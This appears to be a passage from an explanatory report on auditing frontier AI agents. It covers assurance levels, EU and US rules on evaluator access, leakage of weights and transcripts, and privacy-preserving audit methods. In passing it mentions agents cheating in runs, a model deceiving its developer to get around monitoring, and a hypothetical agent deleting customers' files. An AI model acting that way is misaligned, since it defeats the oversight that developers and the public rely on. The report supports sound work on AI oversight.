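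Under a presumption of non-compliance, the developer would have to supply at least 299 random transcripts, all of them clean, to show that the rate is below 1%, so it would want to release more evidence. A rule that requires only a "statistically significant" audit, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools does, does not specify who has to prove what.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. At the lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes but largely have to assume the company is honest. At the highest, they should be able to detect deliberate deception.

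| Level | Typical evidence | What an auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks of queries to several versions of one system, including its reasoning; company statements; some interviews | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months of work; partial access to internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
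| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring; full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotage of the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Several independent teams; logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

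Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need new technology, but might be ready in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

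An audit based only on transcripts would fall below AAL-1, because the auditor couldn't query the system or interview anyone. That ranking seems right if the developer picked the transcripts, but less so if they are a large random sample of customers' runs, which contains evidence that an AAL-1 audit lacks. Current customer transcripts also come from the system in use, whereas an AAL-1 test can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the system's prompts, filters or tools.

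A developer's own logs also rank surprisingly high on these scales. Samples of training and testing logs first appear at AAL-2. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places transcripts of a developer's internal red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, in the most generous of three grades of disclosure. A transcript audit can therefore involve little access to the model and still need information that few outsiders receive.

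### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on evaluators' access. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is voluntary, and the European Commission says it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing it is one way for them to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. When the code's first draft proposed outside tests of these models, The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for them.

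Developers that sign the code must have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They must give the evaluators adequate access, which "as appropriate" includes activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

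A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if the developer searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. The words "as appropriate" are also open to wide interpretation. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information could be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in abilities would call for partial access to internals.

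After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and its chains of thought. The evaluators could then read reasoning that a public interface hides, but they get transcripts only of their own tests, not of customers' runs. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 working days.

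The Code of Practice also requires developers to give some transcripts to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each relevant evaluation, a developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. For agents, a sample can be a whole run. If an agent cheats in 5% of runs, there is only a 23% chance that five sampled runs will include one where it cheats. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provision's usefulness depends on whether it does.

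According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information or access to models under these rules until 2 August 2026.

The AI Act's logging duties apply to a different group, high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but probably wouldn't include the invoice agent. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Authorities can request the logs, but third-party auditors have no general right to them. The Act also doesn't require logs to contain everything in an agent's transcript, such as its reasoning.

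These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and state how far third parties took part in assessing a new model, but they don't have to involve any third parties. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could hardly recognise such a case without reading its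 agents' logs, so the law gives it some reason to keep them. The duty to report could also discourage a developer from reading them closely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state gives outside auditors a right to query a model or read its logs. Brundage and colleagues also judge that the two laws only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, whereas the EU's code covers it fully.

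### What could leak

Developers' greatest fear about deeper access is that someone will steal or reconstruct the weights. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and nobody could undo the theft. Charnock and colleagues note that even with limited access, outsiders can learn about a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.

In a simplified case, suppose the last layer of a model turns 4,000 internal numbers into a score for each of 100,000 possible tokens, and an auditor collects the full list of scores for each of 5,000 different prompts. However varied the prompts are, at most 4,000 of these lists can be independent, and the rest will be combinations of them. The auditor can therefore find the layer's width, here 4,000, by counting the independent lists. The width is a trade secret, but an auditor who learns it still knows very little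 about the weights.

Casper and colleagues similarly argue that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, while some combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct much more. Developers therefore need to judge each request individually, because a general rule such as "no weights" could be both too strict and too lax.

Few people can interpret a model's internals, and many of them hold shares in the companies they would be auditing. The settings for fine-tuning can take a developer weeks or months to get right, so an auditor may need the developer's code and help. Reading transcripts requires less specialised knowledge, although the experts who check the labels still have to understand the agent's work.

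Sharing transcripts has other dangers. The invoice agent's log could contain customers' names, what they paid, and the company's source code. The log of an agent with access to email might include medical details or passwords. Removing names doesn't solve this, because a few unusual facts can identify a person or a company. Transcripts from training also reveal trade secrets.

Some customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their data. Even a complete set of stored logs would leave out these customers, who may give agents the most sensitive work. An auditor should therefore ask what share of an agent's work was never stored, and should not apply the audit's results to that share.

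Stolen weights could endanger the public, while leaked transcripts mostly harm the users and companies that appear in them. Developers can avoid much of the privacy risk by first sharing transcripts of their own tests, which usually involve no real customers. They would still have to remove dangerous material, such as details about pathogens, from some of these transcripts, but privacy seems a weak reason to withhold the rest.

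### Ways to look without taking anything away

Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which auditors could analyse a model's activations and gradients without being able to copy its weights. Auditors might develop their tests on a mock model, then send them to the developer to run on the real one. Commercial fine-tuning services already do a small part of this by letting customers train a model without receiving its weights. Building an interface flexible enough for a full audit was still a research problem when they wrote.

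Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack have since worked on OpenAI's premises, though they read transcripts there and did not examine the main model's internals.

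A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The hardware can prove to outsiders which program is running there. A developer could put a model in the enclave and an auditor could add confidential test questions, and neither would see what the other supplied. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

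Enclaves may suit transcripts even better. The developer and auditor could agree on a scanner, run it on encrypted logs inside the enclave, and release only the number of flags. The auditor would know that exactly the agreed scanner had run, and nobody outside the developer would read a customer's messages. A public demonstration exists, but it isn't secure enough for real data.

However, an enclave can't show that the developer put every log into it. The count is also much less useful if nobody can correct it for false alarms and missed cases. To correct it, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts, which the enclave was meant to avoid.

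Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, summarises how people use Claude. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model names each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, because a summary of a few conversations could identify someone. Of all these arrangements, Clio has had the most use at scale, on large numbers of real conversations, but Anthropic's own staff have run it.

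Clio works well for learning what people commonly ask an AI model to do. For audits, its minimum group size is a serious drawback because it can hide the rare behaviour an auditor most needs to find. Suppose a system protects users by hiding every group with fewer than 100 conversations. If an agent deleted customers' files in 60 runs out of a million, those runs would disappear from the results or end up in a larger group about managing files. A scanner written for file deletion could count those 60 runs without describing any of them, but the auditor would have to know in advance to look for deletions.

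Developers can also let an evaluator work inside the company for a time, as Anthropic has done with a red-teamer from METR. An embedded evaluator can ask questions no outsider would have thought of and see where the logs come from and which ones are missing. But the evaluator depends on the company's goodwill and may gradually adopt their colleagues' view of what counts as a problem, so they are no longer a fully independent coder in Krippendorff's terms.

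Combining these arrangements would address some of their weaknesses. An embedded evaluator could check that every log reaches the enclave, then read a random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts on the company's premises. The private text would stay there, and the public would get a rate with a measured error. A second evaluator, from another organisation, could label the same sample without seeing the first one's labels. The two could then publish how closely their labels agreed without releasing the transcripts.
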